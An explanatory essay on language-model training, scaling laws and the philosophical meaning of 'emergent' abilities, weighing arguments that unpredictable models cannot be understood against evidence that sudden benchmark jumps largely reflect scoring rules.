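# Chance in training, emergent abilities, and whether unpredictable language models can be understood

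## How a language model is trained, and the argument that it cannot be understood

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes a probability for each possible next word based on the text so far, adds one of those words, and repeats the process. This can produce essays, translations, computer code and the answers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers build a network with a very large number of adjustable settings, then run an automatic procedure that adjusts them using a large amount of text. No programmer writes the model's rules for adding two numbers or translating from French, and engineers test the trained model to find out what it can do. The tests have produced surprises, and the training procedure uses random numbers. Some philosophers and AI researchers have argued, partly from these facts, that nobody will ever be able to explain how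 the models do what they do.

### Training

The network receives text as tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks, each with its own number. It performs a long series of multiplications and additions, with a simple non-linear operation between layers. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters, or weights. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), models have anywhere from millions of parameters to more than a trillion. The network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a network given the phrase "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next word, and "the" 0.33.

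Before training, the parameters are random numbers and the predictions are worthless. A training run is one complete training of a model, from these starting parameters to the final ones. Most of it is a single loop:

1. The network receives a batch of text and predicts each token from the tokens before it.
2. A program computes the loss, a measure of how badly the network predicted. For one token the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. If p is 0.25 the loss is 1.39, if p is 0.5 it is 0.69, and a perfect prediction has a loss of 0. The program averages this over the batch.
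3. Calculus then gives a slope for every parameter: how fast the loss would rise if that parameter alone went up a little. The full list of slopes is the gradient.
4. Every parameter moves a small step against its slope. In symbols, θ_new = θ_old − η × slope, where θ is the parameter and η is a step size that the engineers choose.
5. The next batch comes in.

This is gradient descent, and developers use it to train a modern model on trillions of tokens of text. They usually then adjust the parameters further using examples of instructions with good responses, and people's judgements of which answers are better. After training, the parameters are fixed. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, a user's prompt changes only the context and the activity in the network.

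The training loop contains no instructions about arithmetic or literature. The network learns about them because doing so helps it predict text. Its loss on a sentence that begins "The square root of 4 is" will be lower if it gives "2" a high probability, and the same is true of the right name in a sentence about who wrote a novel. According to an explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, programmers specify a general algorithm for learning from data, not how the network should produce a given result, so people discover a new model's abilities instead of designing them.

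### Where chance enters

Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, lists the sources of randomness in these systems. Four of them matter here.

The starting parameters are chosen at random. They have to differ from one another, because identical parts of a network would receive identical adjustments and stay identical. A program also shuffles the training text, so two runs can process the same documents in different orders. Each step of gradient descent starts from the parameters that the previous steps produced.

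Both draws are only pseudo-random. They come from a generator, a program that starts from one number, the random seed, and computes a long sequence with no visible pattern. The same seed always gives the same sequence. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 20* (Thomas, 2025) describes an everyday use of seeds. The code in a textbook on building language models sets the seed at the top, so readers who run it get exactly the results printed in the book. Anyone who has recorded the seed can draw the same starting parameters and data order again, or change only the seed to test how much the draw mattered.

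Rounding is a less obvious source of chance. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long addition depends on the order of the terms. Suppose a machine keeps four digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1000, it rounds the sum back to 1000, and the same happens when it adds another 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first and then adds their sum to 1000, it gets 1001. The chips that train language models split each calculation among thousands of units working in parallel, and the order in which the partial results are combined can vary from run to run, even with the same seed. Engineers can force a fixed order, but this usually makes training slower.

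Such differences are tiny, but every step of training builds on the last. Havlík cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen (2021) on neural networks in which changing a single starting parameter by about 10⁻¹⁰ could have the same effect as randomly choosing all the starting parameters again. He compares this to the weather, which follows deterministic laws but is extremely sensitive to its starting conditions.

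Chance also affects a trained model's answers. The network computes a probability for each possible next token, and separate software picks one by a weighted draw. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw picks less likely tokens; at zero, the software always takes the most likely one. Because of the draw, the same question can get different answers even though the model has not changed. A network with fixed parameters computes the same probabilities from the same input (rounding aside), as Havlík accepts.

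Calling language models random can mean that nobody knew in advance which model a training run would produce, or that nobody knows which answer a given model will produce next. Questioning the model repeatedly deals with the second kind of uncertainty quite well, because it shows how often the model gets a task right. The argument that language models cannot be understood depends mainly on the randomness of training.

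### What developers can calculate beforehand

Training is not a leap in the dark in every respect. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to their final losses. Researchers call such a formula a scaling law, and this one has become the standard:

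L(N, D) = e + a/N^α + b/D^β

L is the loss at the end of training, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. The other five symbols are constants from the fit (Hoffmann and colleagues write three of them as capitals, E, A and B). The constant e is the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor. It is above zero because even a perfect model of English could not predict with certainty which of several suitable words a writer will choose. The term a/N^α is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and b/D^β is the extra loss from training it for a limited time on a limited sample of text. The constants a and b set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

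Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph and found that the original constants fitted them badly, partly because of rounding and partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their values are e = 1.8172, a = 482.01, α = 0.3478, b = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With these, a model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens should reach a loss of 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.53. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their findings, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives a loss of 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 = 1.97. The typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct next token therefore rises from about 8 percent to about 14 percent, and e limits it to about 16 percent. The improvement takes roughly 4,900 times as much computation,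 since computation grows with N times D.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the parameter counts originally used to fit the formula were ambiguous by up to 15.2 percent, and found that the main results held whichever count they used. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes the runs it was fitted to well, but that its predictions get worse as the gap in computation between those runs and the predicted ones widens.

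The formula's omissions matter more to the argument about unknowability than its error bars do. It doesn't include the seed, so it predicts the same loss for any two runs with the same N and D. It also leaves out individual abilities. L is an average over all kinds of text, and sums with three-digit numbers make up a very small share of that text, so a model could become much better at them with hardly any visible effect on L. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how average loss can follow a smooth curve while scores on single tasks rise, level off or even fall as models grow. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) had already called it paradoxical that developers could predict the loss of their next model but not what in particular it would be able to do.

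### The argument in four steps

Researchers measure a language model's abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. The argument that these models cannot be understood starts from their benchmark scores.

1. Abilities appear suddenly as models grow. Small models score no better than guesswork on some benchmark, and then a larger one does far better.
2. Chance in training decides which abilities appear, and when. The same recipe with another seed may give a model that lacks the ability.
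3. So nobody can forecast the abilities of a model before training it.
4. What nobody can predict, or derive from the parts of a system, nobody can explain.

Therefore language models are unknowable in principle, which means beyond explanation whatever the effort, the tools or the computing power.

Few authors hold every step of the argument, though Havlík comes closest. Worden, in *AI and World Models* (2026), holds that no tractable theory of a large network is possible, an argument that rests on the number of parameters and does not require abilities to appear suddenly. Cheng, in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026), holds that the valuable abilities are those that no set of readable rules can capture. Arvan, in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), holds that no evidence can settle what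 a model has really learned. Wei, Tay and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), made the best-known version of the claim that abilities appear suddenly, and concluded that extrapolating from smaller models cannot predict them. That conclusion does not commit them to saying that the abilities are inexplicable. Because the full argument combines claims from different authors, an objection to one step may not affect a particular author's position.

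The links are also of different kinds. Whether abilities appear suddenly and how much the seed matters are empirical questions. The answers alone cannot establish the next claim, that nobody can forecast abilities. Sudden jumps prevent forecasting only if nobody can work out where they will come, and chance prevents it only if nobody can work out the odds. Water begins to boil suddenly, but at a known temperature, and a casino cannot predict a single spin of the wheel but can predict its yearly takings fairly well. The step from prediction to explanation is a philosophical claim, and the argument depends mostly on it. Without that step, the argument shows at most that language models will keep surprising their developers.

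Much of the confusion comes from treating three complaints about an ability as one: that nobody predicted it, that nobody has explained it, and that nobody could explain it. Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, lists the first two separately, saying that many important behaviours emerge unpredictably and that experts are "not yet able" to interpret the models' inner workings. The "yet" leaves open whether they ever will be. CSET accepts the first complaint but rejects the third, calling unexpected abilities "neither magical nor inexplicable". Worden makes the third and strongest complaint, saying that the lack of a theory is "not just a limitation of today's engineers".

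People can often explain events they could not predict, as investigators regularly do with air crashes. They can also predict what they cannot explain. Researchers get the scaling law's constants by fitting a curve to finished training runs, so they can use it to forecast a loss without knowing how the network achieves it. Steam engines ran for decades before thermodynamics explained their efficiency, so a long wait for an explanation is poor evidence that none exists.

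Each of these claims also needs different evidence to settle it. To find out whether anyone predicted an ability, we can check whether somebody published a forecast before the training run. Whether anyone has explained it depends on the state of research, so the answer can change from one year to the next. The claim that nobody could explain it covers all future research as well, so no list of failed attempts can establish it. It needs an argument that no explanation is possible. If the claim is about every ability of every language model, one adequate explanation of one ability is enough to refute it. If it is only that some abilities can never be explained, its defenders have to say which ones, and why those.

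## What "emergent" means

The argument that language models cannot be understood begins with their "emergent" abilities. Researchers use "emergent" in at least five senses. Most are compatible with a complete explanation, one makes explanation easier, and only one would rule it out permanently. Three examples help distinguish them: a moving pattern in a simple computer game, the pressure of a gas, and a language model that adds three-digit numbers.

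### Abilities that surprise people

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Size here mainly means the amount of computation, the number of parameters and the amount of training text, according to the review *Emergence* (2025). Three-digit addition is a standard example. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) cite scores of 1 percent for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8 percent for one with 13 billion and 80 percent for one with 175 billion.

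This means that anyone who extended the trend from the two smaller models would have guessed wrong about the largest, but it gives no information about the inside of any of them. Havlík objects to the definition for this reason, and imagines that engineers had only ever built large models. Nobody would then have seen a small model fail at addition, so addition would not count as emergent, even though the large models would be exactly the same.

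Other authors call an ability emergent if nobody explicitly trained the model to have it. Krakauer and colleagues found this usage in work on analogies, legal reasoning and numbers. This definition is hard to apply because the main training loop rewards only predicting the next token, so on a strict reading even spelling is emergent. But learning to add helps with that prediction, so one could equally say that the text trained the model to add. Krakauer and colleagues suggest that such a large amount of training text may act as a kind of programming language.

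Whether something is called emergent depends mostly on what the developers had in mind. *Varieties of Emergence* (Chalmers, 2002) discusses an operating system that becomes overloaded at about 35 users. The number 35 is not part of the design, but an engineer could work out where it comes from.

### Weak emergence

The philosopher Mark Bedau has a more exact definition, which he illustrates with the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. The game has no players and runs on a grid of square cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, a living cell with two or three living neighbours survives, and every other cell dies or stays dead. A glider is a pattern of five living cells that regains its shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal, even though the rules contain nothing about movement.

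In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) considers a system made of small parts that follow a rule. The system's external conditions are its starting state and whatever enters from outside or happens by chance along the way. A large-scale state of the system is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rule and these conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule over and over and looking at the result.

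A lone glider fails this test. After 4n steps it will be n cells along its diagonal, so anyone can say where it will be after four million steps without computing the steps in between. Most random starting patterns are different: to learn whether one will soon produce a glider, people have to run it. The same goes for the R pentomino, another pattern of only five living cells, which throws off gliders and debris for 1,103 steps before it settles down. Bedau admits to having no proof that these cases lack a shortcut. The evidence is that nobody has found one. (Chalmers uses "weak emergence" more loosely, for large-scale facts that are unexpected given the small-scale rules, and on that usage gliders do qualify.)

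The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls the lack of a shortcut computational irreducibility. His *A New Kind of Science* contrasts systems like an idealised planet, whose future position can be calculated from a formula, with systems whose outcome people can find only by tracing every step. MathWorld's *Computational Irreducibility* adds that faster hardware shortens the wait but doesn't provide a shortcut, and that repetitive behaviour, such as a glider's, is always reducible. Bedau's *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* treats weak emergence and computational irreducibility as the same thing.

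A weakly emergent state takes a lot of computation to predict, but someone with the rule, the external conditions and enough computing time can predict it with certainty. Bedau imagines a supercalculator far faster than any real machine, which would still have to go through the steps but would get the right answer. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports that some critics think "underivable except by simulation" describes only the limits of our knowledge. Bedau holds that it concerns which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. If the critics are right, weak emergence is even less of an obstacle to a future explanation.

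The definition fits the training of a language model quite well. D is the rule for updating the parameters. The external conditions are the starting parameters, the training text and its order, and chance differences in rounding. The result can be derived even though chance plays a part, because anyone with a complete record of the random draws and the rounding could repeat the run and get the same model. If there is no quicker way than doing the run to find out whether it will produce a model that can add, the ability to add is weakly emergent relative to the training recipe.

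Deriving a model's ability to add is easier once training has ended and the parameters are fixed. There are 900 three-digit numbers, so there are 810,000 possible sums of two of them. A computer can run the model on all of these and count the correct answers, which derives the ability from the parameters by simulation. There may also be a shorter derivation, depending on how the model adds, and researchers have to look inside the model to find out.

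### Emergence as a simpler description

In complexity science, emergence often makes a system easier to understand. For Krakauer and colleagues, emergence requires at least a coarse-grained description, one that leaves out most of the detail and can still predict the system's behavior from a few large-scale quantities. They read the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 article "More Is Different" to mean that new variables and new rules describe a large system. Wei and colleagues cited the same article for the looser idea that a change in quantity can become a change in quality.

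The pressure of a gas is a good example. The air in a room consists of trillions of trillions of molecules, and *Prediction* (2010) notes that the path of each one becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. Nobody needs the paths to calculate the pressure. Take a molecule of mass m in a cubic box with sides of length L, and suppose that it moves towards one wall at speed u. It hits that wall once every 2L/u seconds and transfers a momentum of 2mu each time, so its average force on the wall is mu²/L. Now add up the forces from N molecules and divide by the area of the wall, L². If the molecules move equally in all directions, the average of u² is one third of the average squared speed, which we can write as ⟨v²⟩. With V for the volume of the box, the pressure is

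p = N m ⟨v²⟩ / (3V)

Four numbers replace the positions and velocities of all the molecules. Because the formula is a shortcut, pressure is not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense. Bedau calls such properties "resultant", meaning that people can predict and explain them from the parts. Krakauer and colleagues, however, consider pressure an example of the most useful kind of emergence.

A system can also be irreducible in detail and simple on a large scale. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, built coarser versions of cellular automata, the family of grid systems that includes the Game of Life. These versions reproduced the large-scale behaviour of the originals, and some irreducible automata became predictable in this way. Bedau gives a non-mathematical example using two variants of the Game of Life. If birth and survival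 both require exactly three living neighbours, every starting pattern soon collapses into a few small leftovers. If both require exactly two, almost every pattern grows into a chaotic mass that spreads over the whole grid. Nobody can predict exactly which leftovers will remain without running the system, but anyone who has watched a few runs can predict the general outcome.

Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions and expect an emergent system to meet at least some of them:

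- Adding more parts produces a new internal organisation that has a simpler description.
- The system reorganises abruptly, as water does when it freezes, and again a new description fits.
- The system forms compressed internal representations and uses them.
- It develops a small internal "alphabet" for the regularities in its data.
- What it has acquired for one task helps with different tasks.

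A jump in a benchmark score alone does not establish any of these. As Krakauer and colleagues point out, a program that works only once its last piece is in place also improves suddenly, and nobody would call that emergence.

Krakauer and colleagues are also cautious because a language model's complex behaviour may just reflect the complexity of what went into it. A quartz crystal produces a voltage under pressure because of simple interactions among huge numbers of silicon and oxygen atoms, which nobody selected for that purpose. Training, by contrast, adjusts each of a language model's parameters individually, using an enormous amount of human writing. Krakauer and colleagues therefore want evidence from inside the network as well as test scores.

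Suppose two models answer every three-digit sum correctly. One has stored 810,000 answers, and the other adds the columns and carries the ones. Only the second model has a coarse-grained description of the required kind, in which a few digits and carries predict the answer and most of the other activity makes no difference. By this standard, only the second model has an emergent ability, and it is also much easier to explain, contrary to the usual assumption that an emergent ability must be mysterious.

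Krakauer and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergence in language models is provocative but incomplete. One of their better candidates is a small network that learned from lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and formed an internal representation of the board. But they note that another study described this representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and they see only weak evidence that the network relies on it. Their demanding standard can exclude real and useful abilities. When a claim of emergence fails the standard, it means only that nobody has yet shown a simpler description, which doesn't support the view that language models can't be understood.

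### Strong emergence

According to Chalmers, a phenomenon is strongly emergent if truths about it are "not deducible even in principle" from truths about the lower level. Even someone who knew all the lower-level facts and could reason without limit could not work it out. Chalmers developed the same distinction in the chapter *Strong and weak emergence* (2006), and he thinks that strong emergence from physics would require new fundamental laws of nature. Only this sense of "emergent" would imply that a phenomenon is unknowable in principle, at least to someone who starts from the parts.

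Chalmers sees one clear case of strong emergence, consciousness. A colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about the brain still could not deduce what it is like to see red. Chalmers says gliders are not strongly emergent, because they follow from the rules and the starting pattern. A 1990 note printed at the end of the same paper includes "connectionist networks", an older name for neural networks, among the systems whose emergent properties can be deduced, "perhaps with great difficulty".

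Bedau finds strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" and sees no role for it in current science. *Emergence in Solid State Physics and Biology* (2020) defends it, partly by arguing that higher levels need new concepts. But new concepts alone do not prevent deduction. Pressure, for example, does not apply to a single molecule, yet the calculation above derives it from molecules. Schmickl (2022), in *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, argues that some properties of the Game of Life should count as strongly emergent because no consistent model built from the cells could explain them in advance. But anyone can derive them by running the rules, so they are not strongly emergent in Chalmers's sense.

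Murialdo, Cespedes and Cifuentes, in *A deductive argument for strong emergence based on the Halting Problem*, appeal to the proof that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. Bedau applies the same proof to the Game of Life to show that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary pattern will ever settle down, though every step of every pattern can still be derived. A language model computes each token in a limited number of steps, so that computation always finishes.

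Strong emergence is unlikely in a neural network. The developers of a language model can read every parameter and record every operation, so they have a complete list of its small-scale facts, which nobody has for a living brain. These operations produce the model's output, and the output determines whether the model can add. For an ability like this to be strongly emergent, the model would have to give answers that its operations do not produce, and nobody has reported such a model. If Chalmers is right about consciousness, knowing every operation might not be enough to tell whether a model has experiences, but the argument about unknowability is about abilities.

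### Havlík's argument

Havlík knows these distinctions and cites Bedau's definition with approval, but still concludes that mechanistic explanation cannot give people what they want from it.

1. Training is a non-linear process full of chance, and it is extremely sensitive to small differences.
2. There is no analytic way to get from the behaviour of individual neurons, the network's simplest units, to the abilities of the whole model. There is no analytic way back from the abilities to the neurons either. Havlík calls the two levels "symmetrically irreducible".
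3. The only way to find out which abilities a model will have is to make them occur. Havlík therefore prefers to speak of "realisation" where Bedau speaks of simulation.
4. So even a detailed description of every neuron's activity would not allow anyone to deduce, in principle, how the model generalises to new cases. Trying to demystify emergence with a mechanistic explanation is "not a satisfactory goal".

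Havlík also says that the indeterminism of neural networks is "only apparent", so the conclusion cannot depend on real randomness in the trained model.

The second premise is plausible if "analytic" means "by a formula that avoids the individual steps". That is weak emergence, and it still allows us to get the answer by computing what every neuron does. Being unable to work backward from the answer to the neurons need not prevent an explanation either. Physicists can explain the pressure of a gas even though they can't infer the arrangement of its molecules from it, since countless arrangements produce the same pressure.

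Replacing "simulation" with "realisation" makes little difference for a network, because a network is itself a computation and an exact simulation of it performs the same computation. The result is still a derivation from the parts. With weather the two are distinct, since a simulated storm produces no rain.

The last step of Havlík's argument does not follow. The premises support the claim that there is no shortcut from neurons to abilities, but the conclusion is that abilities cannot be deduced from neurons at all, even in principle. That conclusion would require strong emergence, and Havlík gives no evidence for it. The premises about chance and realisation also concern training, whereas a mechanistic explanation is usually about a finished model, which researchers can stop at any point, inspect, alter and run again.

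In reply to the comparison with gases, Havlík says that people still debate whether the laws of thermodynamics really follow from the mechanics of molecules, because the derivations rely on experiments and approximations at the large scale. The calculation of pressure gives this some support, since it assumed that the molecules move equally in all directions, which is a statement about the gas as a whole. So if explanation requires strict deduction from the parts alone, even pressure may not count as explained. But physicists regard it as explained, and an equally good explanation of addition would satisfy nearly everyone.

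Havlík argues more generally that the abilities are emergent because the network has them and no single neuron does. Bedau calls this nominal emergence and points out that a circle has it, since none of its points is round. Chalmers remarks that filing cabinets and decks of cards have plenty of emergent properties in this sense. Those properties do not make them hard to understand. Havlík's final position is milder than the argument for unknowability, since he concludes that emergence is a natural process and that the models are incomprehensible only "in a reductionist sense".

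A more worrying possibility, which does not require strong emergence, is that every complete account of a model is too long for a person to follow. Bedau accepts that a derivation by simulation can contain so much accidental detail that nobody can survey it. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram thinks that trained networks are mostly like this. Wolfram trained small grids of simple rules by making random changes and discarding those that made the result worse. One task was to produce a pattern that died out after exactly 50 steps. A tidy solution was easy to construct by hand, but the random search usually found tangled ones with no recognisable mechanism. Wolfram concludes that machine learning finds irreducible processes that "happen" to do the job, and that we cannot expect a "general narrative explanation" of them.

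These grids are tiny, and a mechanism that is invisible in a picture of a system might still show up in experiments on it. Wolfram also allows that every irreducible system contains "pockets of computational reducibility", which is why gases have simple laws despite the chaos among their molecules. But he doubts that the pockets in neural networks will involve anything we care about. For addition, the question is whether the model does something as simple as carrying a one, which researchers can test by experiment.

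## Whether abilities appear suddenly or only seem to

The jump in three-digit addition comes from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained in eight sizes in 2020, each on 300 billion tokens. OpenAI asked the models questions such as "What is 556 plus 497?" after showing them 50 solved examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports these scores:

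| Parameters | Correct answers (percent) |
|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.15 |
| 350 million | 0.45 |
| 760 million | 0.30 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.55 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.75 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.90 |
| 13 billion | 8.4 |
| 175 billion | 80.4 |

On an ordinary graph, the first six scores look close to zero. Google's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (2022) describes the curve as flat up to 13 billion parameters, where it jumps. But the table shows that the score rose sixfold between the smallest model and the one with 6.7 billion parameters, though it stayed below 1 percent. OpenAI trained no models between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the steepest part of the curve is only a line between two points.

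Wei and colleagues collected eight graphs of this shape from five families of models. On an arithmetic benchmark, scores stayed near zero while computation grew by several orders of magnitude, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 and 68 billion for Google's LaMDA. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did far better. In another test, models must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 failed it, and its developers suspected that the network's design was the cause. Google's PaLM, which had much the same design but 540 billion parameters, later passed.

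Many more examples came from BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. Wei and colleagues sorted 210 of them by hand. They judged that performance jumped on 67 tasks, improved smoothly on 58, and stayed at chance for every model on 45, while the other 40 fit none of these descriptions. So even in the best-known case for sudden abilities, they appeared in fewer than a third of the tasks. According to *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), whose author was one of BIG-bench's 450 contributors, performance improved gradually on tasks that depend on knowledge or memorisation, and the breakthroughs came in tasks with several steps or brittle scoring rules.

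### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the models had been improving smoothly all along and that the scoring had hidden it. Take an answer of L tokens (L is a length here, not a loss), and suppose that the model gets each token right with probability p. If the errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability p^L. For an answer of ten tokens this gives:

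| p | Answers fully right (p^10) | Wrong tokens per answer, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 0.028 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.107 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.349 | 1 |

The first improvement, from 0.5 to 0.7, removes two wrong tokens per answer and adds less than three percentage points to the all-or-nothing score. The last, from 0.8 to 0.9, removes one wrong token and adds 24 points. At p = 0.95 the model would get 60 percent of answers fully right. Someone who sees only the middle column would think the model had learned almost nothing for a long time and then learned the task quickly.

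The same reasoning links the jump to scaling laws. A token's loss is −ln p, so p = e^(−loss). Suppose the loss per token on some task falls smoothly with the number of parameters N, as (c/N)^k, where c and k are positive constants. Then

score ≈ e^(−L × (c/N)^k)

For long answers, this curve stays close to zero over a wide range of model sizes and then climbs steeply, even though the loss changes gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors in neighbouring tokens are not independent, but treating them as independent reproduces the shape of the published graphs.

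Small test sets exaggerate the effect. A model that gets one answer in a thousand right has a 90 percent chance of scoring exactly zero on a test of 100 questions, so a reader of the graph will think the model can't do the task at all.

Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, because the answer is a single choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a general one in which the model has a continuous underlying score, and the benchmark awards a point only if that score passes a threshold. If a model slowly shifts probability towards the right option, its mark on that question flips from 0 to 1 when the right option overtakes the others. The threshold explains a jump on one question, but only partly explains a jump on a whole benchmark, because the benchmark averages many questions and the average jumps only if a large number of them flip at about the same model size.

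### Testing the objection

Schaeffer and colleagues first re-scored GPT-3 on two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Under the all-or-nothing score, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped. The jump disappeared when they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, roughly the number of tokens someone would have to change, add or delete to correct the answer. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance on the all-or-nothing score, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer about as fast as the formula predicts.

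This is good evidence that the scoring exaggerated the jump, but weaker evidence that there was no jump. OpenAI offered only four sizes of the model at the time, with nothing between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, and almost any rising series of four points looks smooth. Length can't fully explain the scores either. *a survey on GPT-3* (2022) lists 80.4 percent for the largest model on three-digit addition and 25.5 percent on four-digit addition. If the model got each of three digits right with probability 0.93, which gives 80 percent, a fourth digit should have lowered the score only to about 75 percent, so longer sums must also have made each digit harder.

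Schaeffer and colleagues next surveyed BIG-bench. Of its 39 preferred scoring rules, only 4 produced any of the jumps that researchers had identified by hand. More than 92 percent of those jumps came from two rules, multiple-choice grade and exact string match, which accepts only a perfect answer. This matters only if the other rules had a fair chance to produce jumps, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-bench often scores a task in several ways. They also took tasks on which LaMDA jumped under multiple-choice grade and re-scored them with the Brier score, which measures the error in the probabilities a model gives to the options, and the jumps again disappeared.

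Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported sudden abilities. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, says this is because vision researchers do not use such "harsh metrics". The team trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. They then invented a score that counted only images with an error below a fixed limit, and for some limits the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters also seemed to improve suddenly when they got credit only for a whole sequence of correct answers.

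The image experiments prove that a scoring rule can create a jump by itself, but not that this happened in every language model. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* explicitly does not rule out emergent abilities in such models. It also warns that BIG-bench offers so many combinations of task, score and model family that some will probably appear to show a jump by chance.

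### Useful abilities and smooth curves

One reply is that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. A bank transfer with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account, and a program with one wrong symbol may not run. Wei and colleagues made a similar point about unscrambling words, for which they considered exact match the only sensible score. Havlík cites a version of this reply for continuous scores, according to which a rise from below a task's baseline to above it can matter in practice even if the curve has no break.

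This is right about usefulness. People who rely on a model may well find that it goes from useless to useful within one generation. But that doesn't make the change inexplicable, since p^L explains it completely. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under a binary score but improves continuously under a finer one. That is mostly a question of how to define "emergent", because both curves describe the same model.

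A more damaging reply is that a smooth curve is much easier to find after the large model exists than to predict beforehand. Wei and colleagues had already examined the loss on six BIG-bench tasks where small models scored near chance. The loss improved on all six while the scores stayed flat, but they could not tell from this at what size the scores would start to rise.

GPT-3's addition scores show the problem. By the formula above, −ln(score) equals L times the loss per token, so it should shrink by the same proportion each time the model doubles in size, whatever L is. Between 125 million and 6.7 billion parameters, it fell from 6.5 to 4.7, or about 5 percent per doubling. At that rate, it would reach 3.6 at 175 billion parameters, a score of about 3 percent. The 175-billion-parameter model actually scored 80.4 percent. But between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, −ln(score) fell almost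 by half, from 4.7 to 2.5, and continuing at that rate gives a score of 82 percent at 175 billion.

The second forecast uses two models picked with hindsight, so its accuracy may be luck. The calculation also treats errors as independent. Still, the forecast suggests that the surprise was real and came earlier than the raw percentages indicate. Something changed between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, and a single smooth power law does not account for the bend. The apparent leap from 8 to 80 percent may simply have continued that change. The forecast does not show whether better methods could have predicted the bend.

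### Bends that remain under continuous scores

Wei and colleagues saw similar bends. On three tasks with written answers, the loss had an "elbow" at the size where the scores began to rise. Three such tasks also showed jumps under every score BIG-bench provided, including some that give partial credit. The scoring could still have created these jumps, because a partial-credit score can be non-linear. Schaeffer and colleagues count one standard partial-credit score, which compares the wording of two texts, among those that can create jumps.

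Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, provide better evidence. They trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters from scratch, using the same text, tokenization and basic design. They tested the models on 12 benchmarks in English and Chinese and plotted each score against training loss instead of model size.

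At the same loss, a small model trained for longer performed about as well as a larger one. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematical word problems, every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2. After that, scores climbed gradually. A separate group of 28 smaller models, each trained on up to 500 billion tokens, stayed at chance on these four benchmarks throughout training.

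Du and colleagues then re-scored MMLU and C-Eval with continuous measures. The probability that the models gave to the right option also stayed at chance until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score did improve before that, as the mirage argument would predict, but they explain why this can mislead. For a question with four options, the Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. A model that gives every option 0.25 scores

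(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

On a question with four options, a model that gives each option a probability of 0.25 has a Brier score of 0.75. A model that picks an option at random and gives it a probability of 1 scores 0 when it is right and 2 when it is wrong, for an average of 1.5. A model can therefore halve its Brier score by spreading its probability evenly, without getting any better at identifying the right answer. In these experiments the score was no better than 0.75 until the loss fell below the threshold.

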